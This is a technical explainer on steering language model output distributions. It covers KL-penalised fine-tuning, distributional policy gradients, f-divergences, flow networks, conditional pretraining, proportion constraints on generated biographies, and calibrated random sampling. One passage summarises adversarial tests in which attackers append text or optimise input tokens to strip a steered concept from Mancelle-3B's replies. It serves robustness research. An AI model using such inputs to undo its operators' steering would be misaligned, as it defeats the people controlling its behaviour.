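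At β = 1, the base model scores 0.1 on the objective, the tilt scores 0.16, and a model that always gives the second response scores 1 − log 10 ≈ −1.30. Without the penalty, that last model gets the maximum score of 1, so maximizing the objective leads to the distribution collapse described earlier. If several texts share the highest reward, every way of dividing the probability among them gets the same score when there is no penalty. With a reward of 1 for valid texts and 0 for the rest, the conditional distribution therefore scores no higher than a model that always produces the same valid text.

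The penalty breaks the tie, because the tilt approaches the conditional distribution as β falls to zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests choosing the desired share of valid texts, μ, and computing β from it. Each unit of 1/β adds one to the log-odds of validity, so

1/β = log[μ / (1 − μ)] − log[Z_C / (1 − Z_C)]

where Z_C is the share of valid texts from the base model. If one text in 435 is valid and the target is 99%, β should be about 0.09.

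### Is this Bayesian inference?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that optimising the penalised objective amounts to a Bayesian update, with exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence and the tilt as the posterior. Training is then variational inference, which searches a family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the standard justification of variational inference.

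In the two-response example, the evidence can be thought of as a judge's approval. The judge approves each response with probability exp((r − 1)/β), so a response with the maximum reward always passes. At β = 1, the judge approves the first response 37% of the time. An approved response is therefore the second one with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.37) ≈ 0.23, the same as under the tilt. A smaller β makes the judge stricter. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a weak penalty as an update that treats the observation as almost certain, and a strong penalty as only a modest update.

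Korbak and colleagues conclude from two findings that the KL-penalised objective succeeds because it minimises a divergence. Reward maximisation without the penalty has made text less fluent and more repetitive in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning also work well.

The algebra is correct, but whether the result is a posterior depends on the reward. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, set r to the logarithm of φ(x), a classifier's probability that a text is positive. With β = 1, the tilted distribution would be p(x) φ(x) / Z, the posterior given by Bayes' theorem. They used β = 0.1, which gives p(x) φ(x)¹⁰ / Z, as though ten independent readers had all called the text positive. A helpfulness score has no natural scale,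 so β is then a choice about how much to change the model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such choices. It also does not explain the observation that, during training, average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model.

The more useful part of the argument separates the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it. A bad result can come from a reward that doesn't capture what people want or from training that doesn't approximate the target well, and these problems need different remedies.

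Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) show in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that maximising the penalised reward within any family of models selects the member with the smallest KL(π ‖ t). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is therefore a form of distribution matching whose target is the tilt.

### Where training misses the optimum

These results describe the best possible model. A real training run uses a limited model and noisy updates, and it stops after a finite time. Sometimes the software also does not optimise the stated objective.

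*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how programs implement the penalty. Computing KL(π ‖ p) exactly would require an infeasible sum over all texts, so programs estimate it from sampled texts. Two common estimates of a token's contribution, with u = p/π for that token, are −log u and u − 1 − log u. Both are correct on average, but their gradients may not be. Changing the model's parameters changes both the estimate for a given text and how often the model writes that text. If a program adds the estimate to the training loss, automatic differentiation captures only the first effect.

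With −log u, the first effect averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the model close to the base model. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way became unstable at β = 0.1 and β = 1. With u − 1 − log u, the version used in the popular algorithm GRPO, the average gradient is that of a KL divergence with the base model first, computed token by token. If the two responses in the example are single tokens, the second ends up with probability 0.32 instead of 0.23 at β = 1, and 0.91 instead of 0.9996 at β = 0.1. Subtracting −log u from the reward gives the correct gradient, and Shah and colleagues found that models trained with a correct gradient did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain.

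Even a correct gradient gives weak guidance when β is small. By the identity above, KL(π ‖ t) lowers the objective by only β times its value. In the toy model from the first section, where a valid answer must be longer than one word, a model that always answers "Yes, it is." is 0.154 nats further from the base model than the conditional distribution is. At β = 0.01, this lowers the objective by 0.0015 units of reward, which noise can easily hide.

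Dymetman argues that a small β can be harmful when the model cannot represent the target exactly. He compares two candidate models in an example with three valid outputs and two invalid ones. The first produces valid outputs 93% of the time, and its total variation distance from the conditional distribution is 0.07. The second produces valid outputs 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output, and its distance is 0.54. The second scores better on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064. Lowering β to get closer to full validity can therefore select a model that is much further from the conditional distribution.

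*ARMOR* (2026) reports a related pattern in language models. Strengthening the penalty sharply reduced KL(π ‖ p), the quantity in the objective, while KL(p ‖ π) fell much more slowly. KL(p ‖ π) is large when the trained model almost never writes texts that the base model often writes, so a small KL(π ‖ p) does not mean that the trained model has kept the base model's variety.

Many training runs also stop before they converge. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. A model whose training stops early is not necessarily a tilt of the base model at any β.

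### Training on weighted samples

Distributional policy gradients start from an explicit target t and minimise KL(t ‖ π), with the target first. The gradient of this divergence is minus the average of ∇ log π(x) over texts from the target. Nobody can sample from the target yet, so the method applies importance sampling inside the training loop:

1. Draw texts from a proposal distribution q, which is initially the base model.
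2. Give each text the weight t(x)/q(x), estimating Z from the samples.
3. Adjust the parameters to raise log π(x) in proportion to the weight.
4. When π is closer to the target than q is, use π as the new proposal.

In the two-response example at β = 0.1, the first response has weight 0.0005 and the second has weight 10. Nine draws in ten produce the first response, so those draws have almost no effect on training.

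Korbak and colleagues stabilise the method by subtracting π(x)/q(x) from each weight, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. The weight becomes [t(x) − π(x)] / q(x), which is positive for texts the model generates too rarely and negative for those it generates too often. Once π matches the target, every weight is zero. Without the subtraction, each sampled text would still change the parameters, and these changes would cancel only on average.

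The procedure resembles reinforcement learning with t(x)/π(x) as the reward, but it does not maximise that reward, because the average reward over texts sampled from π is 1 for any model π that can produce every text.

Tests of distributional policy gradients used GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, with constraints such as including a given word, covering a topic or expressing positive sentiment. Plain reward maximisation satisfied the constraints quickly but made the outputs repetitive. Adding a KL penalty limited the repetition, though diversity still fell and training was unstable. Distributional policy gradients stayed closer to the base model and kept more diversity.

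The base model used "amazing" in about one text in 10,000. The improved method needed a million samples, in batches of 256, to raise that to half of the outputs. Without the subtraction, it never reached half at that batch size. Rejection sampling would have yielded about 100 valid texts from the same million samples, so training is worthwhile only for someone who needs many more than that. A user can discard the trained model's outputs that lack the word, or use the model as a proposal for importance sampling, which also corrects its proportions.

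A simpler variant never updates the proposal. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that with a fixed set of base-model samples and a hard constraint, the method becomes ordinary training on the samples that satisfy the constraint. The target is still the conditional distribution, but the model learns only from the valid texts that happened to be in the set.

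### Which way round to measure the distance

If the model can represent the target exactly, KL(t ‖ π) and KL(π ‖ t) are both smallest when the model matches the target. Otherwise, minimizing one can produce a very different model from minimizing the other. Suppose the valid texts are 00 and 11, each with probability 1/2 in the target, and the model must draw its two digits independently.

- KL(t ‖ π) is smallest when each digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model then writes both valid texts, but half of its outputs are invalid.
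- KL(π ‖ t) is infinite if the model ever writes 01 or 10. It can avoid them only by always writing 00 or always writing 11, which drops half of the target.

Each solution is log 2 away from the target by its own measure. A KL penalty does not prevent the second outcome. If the base model draws both digits fairly, valid texts get a reward of 1, and β = 0.1, the best model of this kind writes the same valid text 99.99% of the time, although the tilt gives both valid texts equal probability.

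Go and colleagues generalise the method to any f-divergence, which is the average of f(π(x)/t(x)) over the target t, for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Examples include both directions of KL, total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. For all of them, the program samples texts from π and changes each text's log-probability in proportion to −f′(π(x)/t(x)). The next table shows this weight in three cases, shifted so that a text with the correct probability gets 0.

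| Divergence | Text 100 times too rare | Text 100 times too common | Text that the target forbids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL(t ‖ π) | +99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| KL(π ‖ t) | +4.6 | −4.6 | minus infinity |
| Total variation | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | +3.9 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

When the KL divergence is written with the target distribution first, one rare text can dominate a training update. Putting the model first penalizes the model far more for writing texts that the target makes unlikely. That order is unusable for hard constraints, because the divergence is infinite for any model that can still write a forbidden text.

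Go and colleagues compared the four objectives on 13 tasks. With the sentiment reward, minimising KL(π ‖ t) produced the most positive text and the lowest value of that divergence, but it did not reduce the other three divergences, and the outputs were less varied. On the keyword constraints, minimising KL(t ‖ π) gave the worst results of the usable objectives, even when measured by KL(t ‖ π) itself, probably because its weights were so noisy. Jensen–Shannon balanced satisfying the preference and keeping diversity well in every experiment. The differences persisted as model size increased from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, though even the largest model is small.

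In another experiment, the model could represent the target exactly. Minimising KL(π ‖ t) reduced diversity early in training, but the model later recovered the rest of the target. This suggests that the lasting loss of diversity is at least partly due to limits on what the model can represent. Minimising KL(t ‖ π) still lagged behind, so its noise is a separate problem.

Kruszewski and colleagues apply the same idea to mathematical proofs. The target is the base model conditioned on a correct answer, and a parameter α moves the objective continuously from KL(t ‖ π) at α = 0 towards KL(π ‖ t) at α = 1. When α is just below 1, all correct answers get almost the same weight, so the method turns into plain reward maximisation. They tested it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Low values of α gave the best chance of finding at least one correct proof in 256 attempts,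 while high values gave the best chance of success in one attempt. Low values, which make the model cover more of the target, are therefore better for a user who can check many attempts.

### Generative flow networks

Generative flow networks train a sampler to produce objects with probability proportional to a given score. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) adapt this method to text in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. They call it amortised inference because one round of training replaces a separate search for each new input.

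A common loss for these networks is trajectory balance. For a text x, it is

{log Z + log π(x) − log [p(x) exp(r(x)/β)]}²

*Beyond Normalization* (2026) describes a version that learns Z while training the model. If the loss is zero for every text, π(x) equals the tilt. The texts can come from any source that covers all possible texts, because the equation must hold for each one separately. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) uses this to generate texts and update the model in separate processes, and estimates Z from a batch instead of learning it. Hu and colleagues compare each text with versions of itself that stop earlier, and don't need Z because it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities.

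In their simplest experiment, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for a uniformly random integer between 0 and 100. The original model's distribution diverged from uniform by 3.37 nats. Training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced mostly valid numbers but left them highly skewed, because rewarding every valid number equally doesn't train the model to produce them equally often. Training the model as a generative flow network reduced the divergence to below 0.0001. They note that ordinary training on random integers would also have worked. Their method is meant for distributions that nobody can sample from, such as the distribution over sentences that could come between "The cat was hungry" and "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry".

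On harder tasks, the reported results are for accuracy. With only ten labelled examples, a model that learned to generate reasoning before its answer was 10.9 percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained model at telling subjective from objective statements. This is evidence that varied reasoning is useful, but it does not measure how closely the samples followed the target distribution.

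*GFlowRL* (2026) contrasts such methods with reward maximisation, which can concentrate on a single line of reasoning. This contrast is fair for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but with the penalty both approaches have the same target. *PowerFlow* (2026) describes trajectory balance as a substitute for minimising KL(π ‖ t). Differentiating the loss confirms the connection, since its average gradient over texts drawn from the current model is exactly twice that of KL(π ‖ t). Changing the loss alone therefore does not make the model cover more of the target. The potential advantage comes from training on other texts too. Hu and colleagues added stored texts from earlier in training and texts sampled from a modified version of the model, which can bring back possibilities that the current model has nearly dropped.

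### Training under the mask

A developer who plans to use masking can train the model for it. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) samples three candidate outputs under a grammar mask and adds the best one from beam search. A frozen copy of the original model then scores all four without the mask, because masked probabilities can make an implausible output look probable.

The score combines the average log-probability of the output's tokens given the input with the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the output. The first reward alone can favour generic answers, and the second discourages answers that lose information about the input. Each update raises the probability of candidates that score above the average of the others, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The method needs no labelled answers.

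Training Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters improved masked greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely valid token, by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks. The gain was largest in translating English into glosses (written labels for signs), where the 1-billion-parameter model's BLEU score rose from 0.342 to 0.570. In a separate comparison on this task, the trained model scored 0.554 with a single greedy pass, while importance sampling with ten candidates scored 0.302. Importance sampling was better at classifying scientific abstracts, scoring 0.442 against the trained model's 0.400. For recognising names with the 8-billion-parameter model, beam search without training scored 0.857, compared with 0.787 for the trained model. Each configuration had only one training run, so the reported margins do not include variation between runs.

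GrammarRL makes masked outputs more useful, but it does not train the model toward the conditional distribution. Its two rewards are designed to change the relative probabilities of valid outputs, and greedy decoding returns one output per input. A new grammar also requires new training.

### Learning the condition from labels

The methods so far start with a trained model. Another approach puts the condition into the training text. If each document begins with a label, ordinary next-token training teaches the model the distribution of documents given that label. To generate text, the user supplies the label as the start, and the model samples exactly from its own distribution given that label. This method needs no rewards, importance weights or estimate of Z.

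A model trained on a labelled corpus learns the distribution of that corpus. A base model that had learned the same corpus perfectly would give the same result when conditioned on the label. In practice, both models are imperfect, so their results can differ, and if the labels are wrong, the trained model learns the wrong condition.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) traces this approach through two earlier systems. CTRL (Keskar et al., 2019) took its control codes from existing information, such as a document's web address or Reddit forum. Korbak et al. (2023) labelled segments of the training text as good or bad according to a preference. Asking the model for good text then reduced undesirable outputs, even under adversarial prompts, and the model kept its performance on other tasks.

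An ordinary model has to infer such labels from context. Castillo and colleagues describe a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit, whose next-token prediction is an average of what would come next in each source, weighted by how likely each source seems given the text so far. A few Reddit-like sentences can therefore change its style, so whoever writes the context controls the condition. A model that receives the source as a separate input does not need to infer it.

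Castillo and colleagues' model, Mancelle-3B, extends the idea from one label to 844. They ran training text through a sparse autoencoder, which separates another model's internal activations into many features, and grouped the more interpretable features into 844 units. Each segment of training text comes with a list of some units that are present in it and some that are absent. A separate network, the encoder, processes this list, and the text-writing network can use the encoder's output but cannot change it. They also spliced unrelated segments together so that the model could not predict a segment well from the text before it and would have to rely on the list.

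During normal use, the model predicts the features of the next segment and uses that prediction as the list. To steer the model, a user mixes in a vector for the desired concept, computed from example texts or a one-sentence description.

An AI judge scored fluency, instruction-following and the presence of the concept. Steering was stronger with Mancelle-3B than with Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size and training, whether Pythia was steered by prompting, fine-tuning for individual concepts or either of two kinds of activation steering. Mancelle's steering was about as strong as prompting Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained on over 20 times as much text, but Mancelle's overall quality was lower. Pythia's steering was stronger than Mancelle's after Pythia had extra training to follow a concept named in its prompt.

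The advantage was clearer under attack. In two black-box tests, an attacker saw only the model's replies and wrote text to append to each instruction, aiming to remove the concept while keeping the reply fluent. One attacker revised its text by reflecting on earlier attempts, and the other was trained with reinforcement learning. In a third test, the attacker could optimise four artificial input tokens directly.

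| Steering method | Concept score kept, reflective attacker | Concepts broken, trained attacker | Concept score kept, artificial tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mancelle-3B, vector from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Mancelle-3B, vector from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia trained to follow a concept in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Pythia trained to follow a feature list in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

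Prompting kept only 26% of its concept score on Qwen under the reflective attacker. The specially trained versions of Pythia are a more informative comparison because they had also learned from steered conversations. A still closer comparison is between a 412-million-parameter version of Mancelle and an ordinary 399-million-parameter model trained on the same data with the same recipe. After the attacks, the Mancelle version scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for the concept, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

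The protection covers only text input. Attackers who could directly change the model's internal activations weakened Mancelle's steering about as much as they weakened other methods.

These tests measure whether a concept appears and survives, but not whether the outputs follow the distribution of text with the chosen features. The steering vectors make that distribution hard to define, because training lists mark units only as present, absent or unspecified, while a mixed vector can take intermediate values that no training segment had.

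The method also requires labelling the whole corpus before training. Castillo and colleagues reduced this work by labelling only 54 billion tokens and training on them for almost ten passes. They think this repetition is why Mancelle scored slightly lower than Pythia on benchmarks. Labelling enough text to train in a single pass would take about half as much computation as the pretraining.

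## How can a proportion across many outputs be controlled?

Most of the methods so far give every output the same property or push every output towards a higher score. A user who wants half of a model's biographies to be about women needs to control a proportion across outputs instead. No single biography can meet or break this requirement, because biographies of men and women are equally acceptable. The requirement is one of the moment constraints from the first section. The feature φ(x) equals 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other, and it must average 0.5. Batches will still vary. If each biography has an even chance of being about a woman, a batch of ten contains exactly five biographies of women only about a quarter of the time.

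### Why rewarding each text is not enough

Suppose a program gives every biography of a woman the reward r₁ and every other biography the reward r₀. If a share s of the outputs are about women, the average reward is

s · r₁ + (1 − s) · r₀

This is a straight line in s, so it is highest either when all the biographies are about women or when none are. If the two rewards are equal, every share scores the same. No choice of rewards therefore makes one half the single best share.

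A KL penalty makes the objective curved, so the optimal share can lie between 0 and 1. The optimal log-odds of a biography being about a woman are then the base model's log-odds plus (r₁ − r₀)/β. Suitable rewards can produce any share, but they depend on the base model. If 10% of its biographies are about women, the rewards must differ by β ln 9 to reach one half. If 30% are, the difference must be β ln(7/3), which is less than half as large. Someone therefore has to work out the rewards from the desired share and the base model's share. Korbak and colleagues object that the penalised objective fixes its target only implicitly, through the reward and a parameter β with no clear meaning. They left reward-based methods out of their experiments on proportions.

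### The closest distribution with the required averages

Khalifa and colleagues start from the required averages and derive the scores from them. They use a theorem from information geometry, which they take from a 2004 tutorial by Csiszár and Shields. Suppose that there are finitely many possible texts, that the base model gives each a positive probability, and that at least one distribution has the required averages. Then exactly one of the distributions with those averages is closest to the base model, in KL divergence with the controlled distribution first. If the constraints do not rule out any text completely, this distribution is

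t(x) = p(x) · exp[λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x)] / Z

There is one coefficient λ for each feature φ. The formula is an exponential tilt whose score is a weighted sum of the features.

The proof that t is closest is short. Let c be any distribution with the required averages. The logarithm of t(x)/p(x) is the weighted sum of the features minus log Z. Its average depends only on the features' averages, which are the same under c and t. Under t, the average is KL(t ‖ p). Under c, it is KL(c ‖ p) − KL(c ‖ t). Setting the two equal gives

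KL(c ‖ p) = KL(c ‖ t) + KL(t ‖ p)

The last term is the same for every c, and KL(c ‖ t) is zero only when c equals t.

A hard constraint is the limiting case in which a yes-or-no feature must average 1. No finite coefficient achieves this, but the tilt approaches the conditional distribution as the coefficient grows, as in the first section. The theorem's general form covers this case by first removing every text that the constraints rule out. If all the constraints are hard, the exponential has the same value for every remaining text and cancels. The identity above then becomes the one from the first section, with KL(t ‖ p) equal to −log Z. To combine hard constraints with proportions, Khalifa and colleagues use large finite coefficients for the hard constraints.

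A user can also add constraints later. If the user first finds the distribution closest to the base model that meets some of the constraints, and then the distribution closest to that one that meets all of them, the result is the same as applying all the constraints to the base model at once.

### Raising a feature from 10% to 50%

If 10% of the base model's biographies are about women, the tilt multiplies their weight by e^λ, so their share becomes

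0.1e^λ / (0.1e^λ + 0.9)

This equals one half when e^λ = 9, so the coefficient is ln 9, or about 2.20. The normalising constant is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Each biography of a woman therefore becomes 9/1.8 = 5 times as likely as before, and each of the others 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56 times as likely. The divergence from the base model is

0.5 ln 5 + 0.5 ln 0.56 ≈ 0.51 nats

Requiring every biography to be about a woman would cost −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 nats.

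| Required share | Coefficient | Divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 2.20 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 4.39 | 1.76 |
| 99% | 6.79 | 2.22 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.30 |

For a single feature like this one, rejection sampling draws exactly from the tilted distribution. The program keeps every biography of a woman and keeps each of the others with probability 1/9. It keeps 20% of the draws overall, so each kept biography takes five draws on average, compared with ten if every kept biography had to be about a woman.

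### Fitting the coefficients

With several overlapping features, changing one coefficient also shifts the averages of the others, so a program has to find them together. Khalifa and colleagues use importance sampling:

1. Draw a large sample of texts from the base model (20,000 in their experiments) and record each text's features.
2. Give each text the weight exp[λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x)], and compute the weighted average of each feature.
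3. Adjust the coefficients by gradient descent until these averages are close to the required ones.

The program draws the texts only once, because changing the coefficients changes only the weights. If 100 of 1,000 sampled biographies are about women, giving each of those 100 a weight of 9 and each of the others a weight of 1 raises the weighted proportion about women to one half.

The accuracy of the fit depends on the sample. About 1.2% of the biographies written by Khalifa and colleagues' model were about scientists, or 240 in 20,000. If women were as rare among these as in the model's biographies overall, only about 18 would be about female scientists, and the program would have to estimate the balance of women and men among scientists from those 18.

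### The GPT-2 biography experiments

Khalifa and colleagues tested the method in 2020 on the smallest version of GPT-2, which they had first trained on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. About 7% of the biographies this model generated were about women, compared with about 19% on English Wikipedia. They used a rule based on pronouns to identify biographies about women, and word lists to identify professions. After fitting the coefficients, they trained the model towards the tilt with distributional policy gradients, described in the previous section.

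| Requirement | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% women | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| 40% science | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| 40% art | about 10% | 31.6% |
| 10% business and politics | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% sports | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| 100% sports, 50% women | 17.5%, 7.4% | 92.9%, 31.9% |
| 100% art, 50% women | 11.4%, 7.4% | 88.6%, 36.6% |
| 100% business and politics, 50% women | 10.1%, 7.4% | 82.4%, 37.7% |
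| 100% science, 50% women | 1.2%, 7.4% | 74.7%, 28.8% |

A single model had to meet, all at once, the four requirements that concerned only professions. Every share moved in the right direction, but the share of women never reached 40%.

Part of the shortfall may come from the fitting. The program stopped adjusting the coefficients once the squared error was below 0.01, so with one feature the tilt itself could be off by up to ten percentage points. This cannot explain all of the 13-point gap in the first row, or the larger gaps elsewhere. The rest probably comes from training. In a separate test, Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 in the ordinary way on about 4,100 of its own samples, all containing the word "amazing". At the point in training when the model best predicted unseen samples of this kind, only 56% of its outputs contained the word. Further training raised this share but made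 the model memorise its training samples.

By the identity above, any distribution in which half the biographies are about women is at least 0.65 nats from this base model. For the share that training reached, the minimum is 0.35 nats.

Khalifa and colleagues compared their method's divergence and diversity with those of reward-based methods only for hard constraints, where the reward-based methods lost variety, as the previous section described. When a classifier had to rate the text as very positive, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produced the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" in 4,418 of 10,000 samples. When they used the tilt's unnormalised probability as the reward, all 10,000 samples were that sentence, because maximising a probability favours the single most likely text, even if the distribution is varied.

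Korbak and colleagues later set a target of 25% of outputs for each of four topics. Their lower-noise version of the training method came closer to these targets and to the tilted distribution, especially with small batches.

A user can also correct the remaining imbalance by filtering. If 36.7% of a trained model's biographies are about women, keeping all of those and a random 58% of the others gives equal shares and discards about 27% of the outputs. Filtering this way does not correct any distortion within either group.

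### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

Asking a chat model for the desired proportions may not produce them, because describing a distribution and sampling from it are separate abilities (see the first section).

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the two using surveys. They asked models to reproduce how a group, such as US Democrats or the people of a given country, had answered multiple-choice questions. The questions covered political and social opinions and how likely people were to read particular books. Each model could express the distribution by stating percentages, by writing a sequence of 30 simulated answers, or through the probabilities it gave to each option as its next token. The next-token probabilities determine how often each answer appears when a user asks the same question many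 times and collects one answer each time.

The table shows the average total variation distance from the real survey results.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in sequence | Next-token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |

Assuming that every option was equally popular, which requires no knowledge of the group, gave a distance of 0.363. The next-token probabilities were less accurate than that, and were usually concentrated on one or two options. The sequences did better, but some of their remaining error is unavoidable, because even 30 draws from the real survey results would differ from those results by 0.115 on average.

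Meister and colleagues told a model the exact bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. Its next-token probabilities were still badly wrong, so a lack of knowledge about the groups was not the main obstacle to sampling. The percentages it stated and the sequences of flips it wrote were much closer to the true bias. Meister and colleagues recommend asking such models for the percentages and using a separate random sampler to draw the answers.

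That makes the samples match the model's estimate, which may be wrong. On the US opinion and book questions, GPT-4's stated percentages were 0.204 from the truth, compared with 0.250 for human volunteers guessing the same results. Meister and colleagues consider human accuracy a low bar, since people are known to misjudge the views of their political opponents. The models also exaggerated differences between groups. When told only to answer as Democrats, they rated themselves "very likely" to read a given book 25% of the time, while the real figure was 12%. Showing them real results for five similar questions greatly reduced this error.

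### Repeated requests to newer models

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same weakness in Google's Gemini 3 series. They told each model to act as a security agent that inspects one of four servers, A to D, and to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. They repeated the request 1,024 times, with no memory between requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose C 70% of the time, B 29.7%, A 0.2% and D 0.1%. An attacker who had observed this would succeed 99.9% of the time by attacking D, compared with 75% if the choices were uniform.

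The bias is in the next-token probabilities. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit without letting it reason first, it put 66% of its probability on a single digit. The same model before instruction training gave every digit between 5% and 13.5%, so the later training probably causes much of the problem. Letting the models reason first did not solve it, possibly because the reasoning text already settles on an answer. Raising the temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, brought the samples closer to the target, but they still failed statistical tests, and very high temperatures often produced malformed answers.

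Gemini 2.5 Pro produced digits that were reasonably close to uniform when the prompt listed all its previous answers. But it tended not to repeat recent digits, so the draws were not independent.

Gu and colleagues also found that strong models can convert random numbers supplied in the prompt into samples from a requested standard distribution. The models are weaker at producing the randomness themselves. A user who wants half of the biographies to be about women can therefore use ordinary software to choose each subject's gender at random, with equal odds, and state it in the request. The proportion will be right if the model follows the instruction, but a prompted biography of a woman may not follow the base model's conditional distribution, as the experiments with "amazing" in the first section showed.

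### Training on many valid answers

An external coin works only if the user can list the options and knows their probabilities. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) train models to spread their answers appropriately without such a list. They assembled over 90 tasks with no single right answer, such as predicting one person's survey responses, writing poems in a given format, or drawing numbers from an unknown distribution. Each training text describes a task, then lists many sample answers in random order.

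The model learns to predict the answers but not the description. For the first answer, it sees only the description, so it minimises its average error by matching its probabilities to how often each answer occurs. For later answers, it can also learn from the examples already given. The model trains on the data only once, which discourages it from memorising particular answers.

Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on seven new datasets. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's answer probabilities and the real distribution, so the test covers sampling rather than percentages the model states in its text. The average divergence was 0.228 for the standard instruction-tuned models, 0.083 for the base models and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. In 21 comparisons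 with the base models, Spectrum Tuning did better in ten, equally well in ten and worse in one.

These figures understate the benefit because the calculation ignores probability on invalid answers. The base models assigned about half their probability to valid answers, compared with over 90% after Spectrum Tuning. In 22 tasks with many correct answers, the Spectrum-tuned version of Gemma produced an average of 40.5 different valid answers in 100 attempts when given only a description, while neither of the other versions averaged more than 6.2.

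On general benchmarks with a single correct answer, the resulting models performed about as well as the base models and worse than the instruction-tuned ones. They also often ignored precise instructions about length. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the best single answer and covering a distribution may conflict so deeply that users will need a separate model for each.

### Training on random numbers

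In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained instruction-following models to generate random numbers. In each prompt, they named a distribution and its parameters and asked for one number. They used 24 families of distributions for training and another 12 for testing, including the Poisson and Weibull distributions and a mixture with four peaks, unlike anything in the training set.

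Two training methods can teach a model to produce outputs in chosen proportions. The soft-target method calculates the correct probability of every possible next token and trains the model to match it. Suppose the answer should be a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 12, and each digit is one token. The first token should be "1" with probability 4/12, because four of the numbers begin with 1. Each digit from 2 to 9 should have probability 1/12. After a "1", the model should stop or write 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/4. The hard-target method draws numbers from the distribution and trains the model to predict them. It is simpler, but in a comparison of the two methods it took about ten times as many updates.

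Both methods worked on all four model families tested, with models ranging from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Baldelli and colleagues measured the error as the average distance the sampled numbers would have to move to match the target, relative to the target's spread. Training typically reduced this error by a factor of two to four on new distributions and new parameter values. The two methods performed about equally well with the same number of updates. Adjusting the temperature of the original models matched them only on the smallest model, and only when the best temperature was chosen for each prompt after seeing the results.

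They then tested whether this training affects choices made in words. They gave the models 102 requests, such as to name a random city or animal, and drew 100 answers to each. They also used NoveltyBench, which scores ten answers to the same prompt and gives credit only for good answers that differ from the earlier ones. The table shows results before and after soft-target training for four of the 12 models. The last column combines scores from five tests of general ability.

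| Model | Distinct answers to random requests | NoveltyBench score | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.9% → 49.1% | 3.39 → 4.10 | 0.682 → 0.719 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.8% → 40.1% | 2.27 → 2.86 | 0.716 → 0.677 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4% → 18.8% | 3.39 → 3.13 | 0.480 → 0.463 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.2% → 73.0% | 3.79 → 2.18 | 0.463 → 0.332 |

Eight of the 12 models gave significantly more varied answers after training with either method, while the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models became more repetitive. Greater variety does not show that the proportions are right, because a request for "a random city" does not specify a probability for each city.

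Soft-target training gave mixed results when models had to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer spread evenly among positions A to D. For Qwen3-14B, it reduced the total variation distance from an even split from 0.284 to 0.184. For GPT-OSS-20B, the distance fell from 0.166 to 0.061, but this figure covers only well-formed questions, and the model wrote far fewer of them after training. The share of well-formed questions fell for seven of the 12 models.

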